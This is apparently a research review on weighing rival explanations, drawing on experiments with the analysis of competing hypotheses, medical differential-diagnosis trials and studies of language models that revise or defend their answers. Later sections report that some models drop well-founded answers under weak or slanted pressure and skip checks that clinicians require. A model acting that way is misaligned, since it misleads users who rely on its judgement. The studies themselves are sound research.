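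In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, the two probabilities added up to an average of 95% in the ACH group and 98% in the control group. Support theory predicts this difference, called the unpacking effect, and filling in a table with a column for every hypothesis did not prevent it.

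Mandel and colleagues argue that ACH can make assessments worse. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the differences in total probability and average error could both be due to chance. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. ACH is therefore unlikely to help much on this task, but it could help a little, have no effect or do moderate harm.

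The experiment also doesn't test whether considering rival hypotheses helps, because it compares ACH with a less rigid way of considering the same rivals. The scenario named all four tribes, and the control group had instructions to consider how likely each hypothesis was and to explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Most of them drew their own tables.

ACH had one clear success, which was helping analysts judge how useful each fact was. After the task, the analysts rated the usefulness of the 12 facts, and the researchers compared these ratings with each fact's probability gain, which is how much knowing the fact improves the chance of guessing the right tribe. With no facts, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Someone who knows whether a person is under 40 can guess Dengo if so and Bango if not, and will be right 58.5% of the time, so the gain is 13.5 percentage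 points. The average correlation between the analysts' ratings and probability gain was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group.

In the control group, analysts who were better at recognising useful facts also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but in the ACH group there was almost no relationship (−0.10). The researchers hadn't expected this and suggest that the result needs to be replicated. One possible reason is that ACH helps people compare hypotheses on one piece of evidence at a time but gives them a poor way of combining the evidence.

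Deleting evidence because it adds little on average is risky, even when the average is measured well. Knowing whether people have a job raises the chance of guessing their tribe correctly only from 45% to 45.5%, because most people in every tribe don't have one. But this man has a job, which changes the odds between two tribes by a factor of 2.5.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' answers more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100%. For answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, this means subtracting 5 points from each. The adjustment reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total would have reduced it to 13. After the adjustment, the ACH group and the control group were about equally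 accurate, so most of ACH's apparent disadvantage had come from probabilities with totals that were too high.

Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Averaging the answers of only three analysts achieved most of this further reduction.

These figures look better than they are. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error after the adjustment. The researchers also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the averages approach 25%. But averaging more analysts' answers also brought the ranking of the four tribes closer to the correct one, which didn't happen with random numbers. The analysts' answers evidently contained some information that was hard to see in any one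 analyst's figures.

The correction is easy to automate. If a model gives three explanations of the missed calls probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, a program can divide each by the total so that they add up to 100%. This doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help when the model has ranked the wrong explanation first.

### An explosion, a graffiti case and a murder file

An older experiment is closer to judging a person's motives. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The three hypotheses were that an unqualified crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that static electricity had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others. The participants, half of whom used ACH, read the evidence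 in four rounds and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each one.

People gave more weight to evidence for whichever hypothesis they already favoured. The correlation between their confidence in a hypothesis and their rating of the next round of evidence for it was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.19 for the seven who used ACH and 0.77 for the five who didn't. This suggests a large benefit, but the groups were very small. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no reliable difference.

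The participants also sometimes read support or opposition into evidence that the experimenters considered neutral. ACH didn't make these errors less common, but they were more evenly split between support and opposition. People without ACH mistook neutral evidence for support in 61 of their 78 errors, compared with 53 of 101 for people with ACH. But those without ACH rated the evidence only at the end, so the timing may explain some of these differences. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment can't show whether ACH led to better conclusions.

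The evidence about the Zuma detainee was numerical and perfectly reliable, which real evidence about people rarely is. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates judged whether people suspected of graffiti were gang members or street artists. Each file contained a background check, which described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with codes for their reliability. The participants had first given the probability they attached to each of these terms and codes, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded.

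ACH didn't help on any of the measures. The two probabilities added up to more than 100% in both groups. In pairs of cases with the same evidence but the two answers swapped, people's probabilities differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a borderline significant difference. People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant they had rated as no better than a coin toss had about 30% as much influence on their scores as one they had rated as certain to be right, so three worthless informants could nearly cancel out a reliable one.

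These people were underconfident about which answer was right. With the two probabilities scaled to add up to 100%, their answers averaged 13 points away from 50%, while their own estimates of the evidence justified 33. A method that made them even more cautious would have made their judgements worse.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they did with Irwin, in which people using ACH tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Drawing attention to the overlap made this mistake more common. The same could happen with evidence about a colleague. If three people say she is looking for another job, but all heard it from the same person, a table with a row for each report will count one rumour three times. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) nor the influence of the order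 in which people read the evidence.

The layout of the table may matter too. In a later experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university got the same evidence as text, in an ACH table, or in a table with the hypotheses in the rows. People were least likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in the rows, perhaps because they could read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right.

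The same researchers found that 66% of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets weighed evidence on both sides without any training in ACH. Nine of the 62 relied only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires. When the credibility of the evidence changed, only three of those nine changed their answer, compared with almost all of those who weighed both sides.

### Decisions about guilt

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose 6 of 24 questions to ask about it. Some students had learned about ACH, and the others had received general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them, and the groups didn't differ in how likely they thought it was that the suspect was guilty.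 Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table. The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit, because there was little bias to correct and few students used the method.

Other work on criminal cases also suggests that scoring evidence in writing could help. According to Maegherman's *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (2023), O'Brien found that arguing for the first suspect's innocence reduced bias, but thinking of other possible culprits did not. In a 2018 experiment by Rassin, people who assessed a case with a pen-and-paper tool showed less confirmation bias than people who had only read an alternative scenario. Naming a rival explanation may therefore achieve little unless someone also checks the evidence for and against it.

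People can also test a rival explanation in a biased way. Dutch judges told Maegherman they knew that alternative scenarios were important for avoiding confirmation bias, but their answers suggested that they mainly tried to verify the prosecution's scenario and refute the alternative. A model could do the same when judging a colleague with a sick relative, by looking for more signs of boredom and for reasons to doubt the illness.

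### What defenders of ACH reply

Defenders of ACH can argue that the analysts in the British experiment didn't really use it. Only 5 of the 25 went solely by the inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up both the consistent and the inconsistent evidence. Only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, and 9 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. They had received only half a day of training. The experiment therefore tests what analysts do after a short course, which may not be what Heuer intended.

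This is a fair point about the training, but it does little to defend the count. Most of the analysts ignored the least defensible rule in the method, and following that rule exactly gives the four-way tie. Dhami and colleagues add that army intelligence officers in an earlier study resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A language model might follow the steps more faithfully than people do, but its answers would then depend even more on a faulty rule.

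Another reply is that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities. The British experiment also tested the analysts' rankings. Their average correlation with the correct ranking was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, which is not a reliable difference.

The strongest reply is that real analysis is very different from the Zuma problem. Analysts seldom get a complete list of hypotheses or exact percentages, and much of their evidence is vague or deliberately misleading. Both papers on the experiment answer that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That doesn't quite follow, because ACH is partly meant to help people think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss and keep track of a mass of evidence. In the experiment, the participants had the full list of hypotheses from the start and only 12 facts, which fit on one page. The Iowa experiment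 was closer to real work, with 60 pieces of evidence, but it was too small to settle the matter.

Some supporters recommend ACH for groups because a shared table shows where colleagues disagree. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for or against this. A 2017 review concluded that ACH was effective and that the evidence for it was highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues reject this because the studies were few, small and inconclusive, and hardly any had measured accuracy. Maegherman thinks that ACH isn't ready for use in court but that its essential elements remain promising.

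### What a model should copy

A model should above all copy ACH's practice of estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be under every explanation before going on to the next piece. Britain's defence intelligence manual phrases the question as "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" The answer is the probability used in Bayes' rule, and the question is much clearer than asking whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis. Analysts who used ACH were also much better than the others at recognising which facts were useful, though that result comes from a single experiment.

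Two of the later steps are worth keeping because they take little effort and don't depend on the count, although no experiment has tested them separately. A model that checks whether its conclusion rests on one doubtful item might find that it depends entirely on a user's recollection of a colleague's tone of voice. If the model also lists what would change its conclusion, it gives the user something to find out. The list should also include what would support the conclusion. In the British experiment, the 18 analysts who listed future signs to watch for named 22 that would support their conclusion and 19 that would count against it.

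A model can score hypotheses with Bayes' rule, preferably with a program doing the arithmetic, and shouldn't score them by counting inconsistent ratings. The result will be only as good as the estimates, so a model that invents a base rate for boredom among colleagues may produce a precise but unsupported figure. The model should also treat reports from the same source as one piece of evidence.

Such a calculation doesn't require deleting undiagnostic evidence, because evidence that is equally likely under every explanation cancels out. Deleting it can also do harm. Minutes that record the colleague speaking in the supposedly missed calls would be highly inconsistent with all three explanations, so an analyst following the fourth step might delete them as undiagnostic. Analysts using ACH are also supposed to reconsider their hypotheses at this point, but the method has no column for the catch-all,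 which such evidence favours.

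## Differential diagnosis in medicine and what its trials show

A patient's symptoms usually fit several diseases, so doctors routinely make a list of those diseases, the differential diagnosis, and keep considering them while gathering evidence. Medicine is a good place to test whether listing rival explanations leads to better conclusions, because the right diagnosis often becomes known later.

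### Building the list and cutting it down

*Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes one of the oldest models of how clinicians think. In this model, clinicians form hypotheses as soon as they meet the patient, when they know very little, then work out what else should be true under each hypothesis and check whether it is. Researchers later proposed that experts start with better hypotheses than novices do, which makes their checking more efficient.

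Doctors then rank the diseases by likelihood and by urgency. *The logic of medical reasoning* gives the example of chest pain that spreads to the shoulders, which may signal a heart attack, acute pancreatitis or a blood clot in the lungs. A doctor who strongly suspects a heart attack tests for it with an electrocardiogram and an enzyme test. It may be right to test for a dangerous disease first even when another is more likely. A model that copies this practice has to keep the two rankings separate, or it will treat an explanation as likely just because it is important to rule out.

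Each disease on the list suggests questions that would make it more or less probable, as *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* explains to students. One answer seldom settles the matter. The teaching chapter *Sim 3. Testing diagnostic hypotheses* points out that a yes or no usually just changes the probability of a disease, and that the likelihood ratio measures by how much. For a disease $D$ and a finding $F$:

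$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\text{not } D \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the formula is Bayes' rule for two hypotheses. Because the formula groups all the rivals as "not $D$", a finding with a high ratio may still be useless for telling two diseases apart, as the cough was in McKenzie's experiment.

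Findings can also shorten or lengthen the list. A physical examination may make a disease so unlikely that the doctor can skip an expensive scan. It may also suggest a new diagnosis. In an example from *Sim 3. Testing diagnostic hypotheses*, swelling on one side of the throat points to an abscess in a patient who seemed to have an ordinary strep infection.

According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), doctors should share the working diagnosis with the patient, whether it is a list or a single disease, and explain how uncertain it is.

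### One patient's headache

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a healthy 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. A headache like this is usually harmless, and migraine can also cause trouble finding words. But a stroke, a seizure or a growth in the brain could also explain that symptom, so the doctors ordered scans.

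They began with computed tomography (CT), which Newman-Toker thinks was probably a mistake. CT detects only about 16% of strokes caused by a blocked vessel, so 84% of patients with such a stroke would have a clear scan. If everyone without a stroke also has a clear scan, the likelihood ratio of that result is 0.84. A clear scan would lower a 10% probability of stroke to 8.5%, and the patient would need magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) anyway.

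The scans showed masses that looked like cancer or an infection. A biopsy found signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and the doctors made that their provisional diagnosis. They gave the man steroids and another drug, and he felt better. But MRI scans over the following months showed the masses growing. Four months after his first visit, he returned confused and unable to use language properly, and a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour.

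The word "provisional" disappeared from the records, and the doctors stopped thinking of vasculitis as a provisional diagnosis, though nobody had ever decided it was certain. His improvement on steroids seemed to confirm it, but steroids also relieve the symptoms of brain tumours by reducing the swelling around them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the first biopsy the probability of vasculitis was 80% and that of a tumour 20%. If 80% of patients with vasculitis and 70% of those with a tumour feel better on steroids, the improvement raises the probability of vasculitis only to 82%. If the masses keep growing in 10% of treated vasculitis cases and 90% of tumours, later scans showing growth lower it to 34%. But a team that had let its confidence drift to 99% before seeing the same evidence would still be 93% sure of vasculitis.

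This is premature closure, or settling on one explanation before properly considering reasonable rivals. The doctors had thought of cancer at the start, so asking them for a list on the first day would have added little. They needed to return to the list when the scans changed. A model also needs to do this in a long conversation, where a user may mention something in the tenth message that doesn't fit the explanation from the second.

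Newman-Toker recommends that doctors pause before acting and ask why the diagnosis can't be something else. He also suggests that they attach a percentage to every diagnosis and compare these figures with what their patients turn out to have. In this case, a percentage might have preserved the pathologist's doubts in the later records.

### How often premature closure is to blame

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine. Ninety of the errors injured patients, 33 of whom died. Faults in thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and faults in the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

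More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though less specifically. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 15% of patients on general wards. The reviewers often found that doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. That could mean they stopped looking too soon, or that they wouldn't have thought of it however long they looked.

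Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may also find premature closure too easily. In 2016, Zwaan and colleagues had experts on diagnostic error look for biases in written cases with two equally probable diagnoses. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the final test showed that the doctor had picked the wrong disease, although the doctor's reasoning was the same. Case reviews of errors also leave out doctors who stopped early and were right, so trials are better evidence on whether reconsidering helps.

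### Trials of making doctors think again

In structured reflection, a doctor returns to a case and writes down which findings fit the first diagnosis and which don't. The doctor then lists other possible diagnoses and checks the findings against each. Mamede and colleagues tested this on 36 trainee doctors in Rotterdam (*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, 2010).

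The trainees studied six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had a different diagnosis, so a trainee who relied on memory could easily go wrong. The trainees later diagnosed those four again by structured reflection. These are their average scores out of 4:

| | Other cases, quickly | Look-alike cases, quickly | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
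|---|---|---|---|
| First-year trainees | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year trainees | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year trainees did worse on the look-alikes and often repeated the diagnosis they had just seen. Reflection raised the first-year trainees' scores by 0.28 points and the second-year trainees' by 0.48. But the trainees reflected only on cases they had already diagnosed once, so some of the gain may come from looking at the case a second time.

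Taking a second look probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In a 2015 experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, trainees could review their first diagnoses without any special procedure, and they changed only 8% of the wrong ones.

The mistake that reflection corrected has been harder to reproduce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment that used the same method with 117 trainees and found no significant bias towards the earlier diagnosis. The trainees averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones. Slow answers may come from hard cases, but these times don't support the idea that doctors go wrong mainly by being quick.

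Teaching people about biases has improved diagnosis less than structured reflection has. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases and how to catch them in their own thinking. Another 46 students used that time for private study. The students took the exam more than three weeks later.

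Some exam cases had two correct diagnoses, and 52% of the trained students looked for the second, compared with 48% of the others. In cases with only one correct diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second that wasn't there. When the answer was an uncommon disease, 45% of each group found it. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

Sherbino and colleagues didn't assign students to groups at random, and their study could detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. It also tested a seminar, not a requirement to list rival diagnoses for each patient. Its most useful finding for prompt design may be that students who expected a second diagnosis often found one whether or not it existed. A model told to find hidden motives might also find ones that don't exist.

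In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), Staal and colleagues combined 29 experiments, with 2,732 participants in total, on tools for improving clinical reasoning in general. After they removed three studies in which participants had practised with the tool beforehand, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen doctor with a tool would diagnose more accurately than a randomly chosen doctor without one about 56% of the time. They found no type of tool, user or case for which the benefit was reliably larger.

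### Whose list is it?

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing what a list does by itself. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing freely from 30 tests. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them. The third group did the same using a printed list of 17 possible causes, which included the right diagnosis for three of their six patients. These students knew that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

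The last column below shows confidence minus accuracy. It is only a rough guide to overconfidence, because the confidence ratings ran from 10 (least confident) to 100 (most confident) and were not probabilities.

| | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | 49% | 59 | 10 |
| Own list only | 69% | 53% | 65 | 12 |
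| Own list, with a printed list lacking the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 | 25 |
| Own list, with a printed list including it | 89% | 75% | 73 | −2 |

Telling students to write their own list raised accuracy by 4 points, which could be chance. Giving them a printed list that included the answer raised it by 26 points. When the list omitted the answer, accuracy fell by 6 points, which could also be chance, but the students' confidence rose reliably. This resembles the fault-tree experiments, in which people neglected "all other problems".

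The students without a printed list left the right diagnosis off their own lists in 31% of cases. In at least another 16%, they wrote it down but chose something else. So about a third of their errors came after they had thought of the answer, and a longer list wouldn't have corrected those.

None of the lists changed the number or relevance of the tests the students ordered, either. In principle, a doctor can use a differential to decide what to ask next, but these students don't seem to have used their lists that way.

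### Missing knowledge or missing reflection?

Some researchers conclude from such results that doctors err because they don't know enough, and that telling them to reflect mostly doesn't help. The strongest evidence is that general advice does little while specific medical content improves diagnosis. In 2013, Shimizu and colleagues compared a checklist of questions about one's own biases with a list of possible diagnoses, and only the list of diagnoses improved accuracy. Mamede and colleagues found that careful analysis helped trainee doctors with complex cases and students with simple ones, presumably because people can only reason their way to a disease they know about.

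Knowledge can protect doctors against availability bias. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede and colleagues had 91 trainees in Brazil practise on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards one disease that causes chronic diarrhoea and one that causes jaundice. According to PSNet's summary of the trial, trainees who had not practised on the relevant symptom were twice as likely to repeat the misleading diagnosis.

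But in that practice the trainees compared alternative diagnoses and received feedback. Learning which findings separate one disease from another gave them medical knowledge and also trained them to consider rival diagnoses. The trial is better evidence against teaching reflection in the abstract than against having people compare hypotheses.

Kämmer and colleagues' printed list doesn't fit neatly under either heading. It gave only the names of diseases, but students were correct much more often when it included the right one. Many of them evidently knew enough to recognise the disease but hadn't thought of it. This may also reconcile the view with Graber and colleagues' finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon, since a doctor can know a disease well and still fail to recall it at the bedside.

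Language models may have a similar problem, since Gemma could suggest spite but rarely did so until the story mentioned a grudge. A prompt that asks only for "other explanations" leaves the model to come up with them by itself, like the students who had no printed list. The prompt might work better if it named broad kinds of explanation, such as practical obstacles, family troubles and misunderstandings.

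### Diagnostic systems built on language models

Some medical systems built on language models keep an explicit differential, which is a list of possible diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues (2025) developed one such system. Microsoft's system for sequential diagnosis, by Nori and colleagues (2025), gives separate roles to keeping the list and to challenging it. That division makes sense given how the man with the headache came to harm, since none of his doctors had the job of doubting the vasculitis diagnosis.

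A good result from such a system isn't enough to show that the list of possible diagnoses was responsible. If the system beats doctors, the underlying model may just have more medical knowledge. Comparing the system with the same model working alone is fairer, but the two differ in both the listing and the challenging. A cleaner experiment would remove one role at a time and keep the model, the patients and the available medical tests the same.

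The newest tests look at how models reach a diagnosis as well as whether it is right. For Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, clinicians wrote 333 cases in which a model has to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must get the diagnosis right, ask about every topic that the clinicians consider essential, and take every required action without breaking the rules of the case. Here are four of the 31 models:

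| Model | Diagnosis right | All required actions taken | Essential topics asked about | Passed on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

The pass rates make the models look worse than they are. A typical case has five required actions, so a model that took each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all five in 44% of cases. Still, models often reached the right diagnosis without the checks that clinicians wanted. GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but took all the required actions in 8.7%. Some of the skipped checks were presumably meant to rule out a rival disease, which might be the correct diagnosis for another patient.

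DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly from a complete summary of the patient's intake information but only 29.4% when it had to gather the evidence in conversation, while GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation. Users who ask about a colleague rarely supply anything like a complete summary, so a model that reasons well from one may still handle their questions badly.

Fang and colleagues don't score whether a model kept a differential diagnosis or how confident it was. They describe two models that passed the same case, a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm. GPT-6 Astra recorded a specific diagnosis with low confidence. Qwen3-4B, a small model, became incoherent towards the end and then recorded a vaguer diagnosis with high confidence.

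Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful encounters by stronger models raised its coverage of essential topics on new cases from 39.7% to 77.5% and its diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39%. Imitation evidently taught the model to ask the expected questions, but it still got most of the diagnoses wrong.

### When the question is a motive

A mistaken judgement about someone's motive is harder to correct than a mistaken diagnosis of disease. The man with the headache had a second biopsy, which showed the tumour. No laboratory test shows that a colleague has lost interest in a project, and the closest thing the manager has to one is the colleague's calendar.

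There is also no agreed catalogue of motives to draw a list from. Someone could put a list of 17 reasons for missing calls into a prompt, but the true reason might not be among them. If models respond as the Berlin students did, the list would then make them more confident in a wrong answer. The students were warned that their list was incomplete, so a warning may not be enough for models either. The prompt should also ask for the probability that the true reason is not on the list.

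Psychology falls in between, because it has agreed categories but few laboratory tests. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* tested therapists on written descriptions of patients. The therapists were more accurate and more confident with checklists, which helped them avoid diagnosing disorders the patients didn't have but could also lead them to miss real ones. A manager might accept that trade-off if overlooking a colleague's boredom does less harm than wrongly calling a keen colleague bored.

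Without confirmed answers, it is hard to follow Newman-Toker's advice to compare percentages with outcomes, or to give feedback like that in the Brazilian trial. A model can practise on invented stories with known motives, but the writer decides which clues point to which motive, and real colleagues may not behave like the characters.

On the other hand, the colleague can be asked and usually knows the answer, whereas no patient can report that a headache comes from a tumour. People do sometimes hide their reasons. Suppose that nine in ten colleagues with a sick relative would say so when asked, and that one in ten of those who had lost interest and one in 50 of everyone else would give the same excuse. The colleague's answer can then separate the first two explanations, which the attendance record couldn't do. If the colleague mentions a sick relative, the probability of that explanation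 rises from 25% in the earlier calculation to 80%, and the probability of lost interest falls from 50% to 18%.

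## Asking a model for alternatives or for criticism of its own answer

A user who would rather not ask the other person can still change what they ask the model. Suppose a user cancels on a friend's birthday dinner, and four hours later she replies, "No worries, it's fine." She usually adds a joke. The next morning she suggests having lunch. The user asks a model why her reply was so short. Four kinds of prompt might make it consider more than one answer:

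| Prompt | Example of the wording | Example of what a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| List explanations before answering | "What could explain her reply? List the possibilities, then say which is most likely." | She was busy, she was hurt, or she was relieved because she had invited too many people. Busy seems most likely. |
| Argue against an answer already given | "You said she was hurt. What is the best case against that?" | People who are hurt don't often suggest lunch the next day. |
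| Review the answer for errors | "Check your answer and correct any mistakes." | I said she took all day to reply, but it was four hours. I still think she was hurt. |
| Fill in an ACH table | "Rate each piece of evidence against each explanation." | The ratings in the next table |

As before, the explanations concern the main reason for the reply, and the ratings are C for consistent and I for inconsistent:

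| Evidence | Busy | Hurt | Relieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took four hours to reply | CC | C | I |
| Left out her usual joke | C | C | C |
| Suggested lunch the next morning | C | I | C |

These prompts affect different parts of Bayes' rule. Listing explanations adds rivals to the denominator. Arguing against an answer makes the model reassess how well one explanation fits the evidence, but it needn't produce another explanation. Asking for a review doesn't tell the model what to look for. A review can work well when the answer contains something to check, such as a sum, but the model has nothing to check a claim about the friend's feelings against. The table makes the model compare every explanation with every piece of evidence.

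None of the four covers how often this friend is hurt when somebody cancels, or how likely the true reason is to be missing from the list. The user would have to ask for both.

### Do models find their own mistakes?

In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer without new outside information. This condition matters because a model that fixes its code after seeing an error message may not have been able to find the mistake alone. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems through self-critique. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) starts from this result.

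Later results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) gives average scores for several models before and after Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its answer and then rewrites it:

| Test | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.6% | 40.7% |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA) | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 75.1% | 81.8% |
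| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| Facts that take several steps to find (HotpotQA) | 80.8% | 85.5% |
| Everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 80.0% | 81.1% |

The largest gain, on GPQA, may be misleading. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Models that scored 18.6%, below that rate, were probably losing marks for some other reason, such as giving answers in the wrong format. Scores on the common-sense questions, which are the closest to a question about a friend's message, improved by only 1.1 points.

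An average gain can also hide new mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked how 29 open models changed their answers on three tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gained 25.5 points on school mathematics, although its revisions spoiled 19.1% of the answers that had been right. Suppose that a share $a$ of the first answers is right, and that revision repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. Then:

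$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

With $h$ at 0.191, a gain of 25.5 points is possible only if at most 63% of the first answers were right. A model that started above 84% and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate would get worse even if it corrected every mistake. Self-critique can therefore help most when first answers are poor, but a user usually can't tell how accurate a model's first judgment of a friend is.

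Zhang also found that the wording of the review prompt changed the balance between corrected answers and new mistakes on yes-or-no questions. Using a learned rule to decide when the model should revise helped in some settings, but a fixed policy for every question worked better in others.

### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

A model that has already said the friend was hurt may respond to criticism by holding to that answer too firmly or by giving it up too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated these two tendencies using questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two latitudes, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probability it gave each.

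A second prompt then asked for a final answer. It either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also described a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, which agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. This design wouldn't work with people, because an experimenter can't make them forget what they just said.

The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. The table shows how far its final confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) what Bayes' rule would give, in percentage points:

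| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Showing Gemma its own answer, with no new information, made it 21 points too confident, and it never changed its answer in that condition. Across all conditions, it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it couldn't.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Suppose a model is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's odds of 4 to 1 should be multiplied by 0.3/0.7, which leaves it 63% sure, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence moved 2.6 times as far, it would drop to about 36% and the model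 would switch.

With two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if less confident than | Usually switched if less confident than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually abandoned an answer it had 70% confidence in, even when the advice it received was right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

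In an ordinary conversation, a model's context includes both its earlier answer and the user's objection. The two errors then shift its confidence in opposite directions, which may be why Gemma ended up only 9 points too confident. That fairly small error doesn't mean Gemma weighed the objection properly.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was simply copying its first answer. They gave it the easy task of picking the even number out of two, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. In another experiment, they told Gemma that the visible answer to a latitude question had come from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). So the bias toward keeping a visible answer depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own.

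GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also tended to keep answers that were visible to them. Better models may not resist pressure any better. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compares 14 frontier models on data analysis and reports that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed when pushed towards one conclusion.

These experiments are a weak basis for predicting what happens when a model writes the case against its own answer. The objection contradicts the answer, so the model may give it too much weight. But the model also wrote the objection, and the experiments didn't test whether a model treats its own objections like an adviser's.

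### More confidence in its own words

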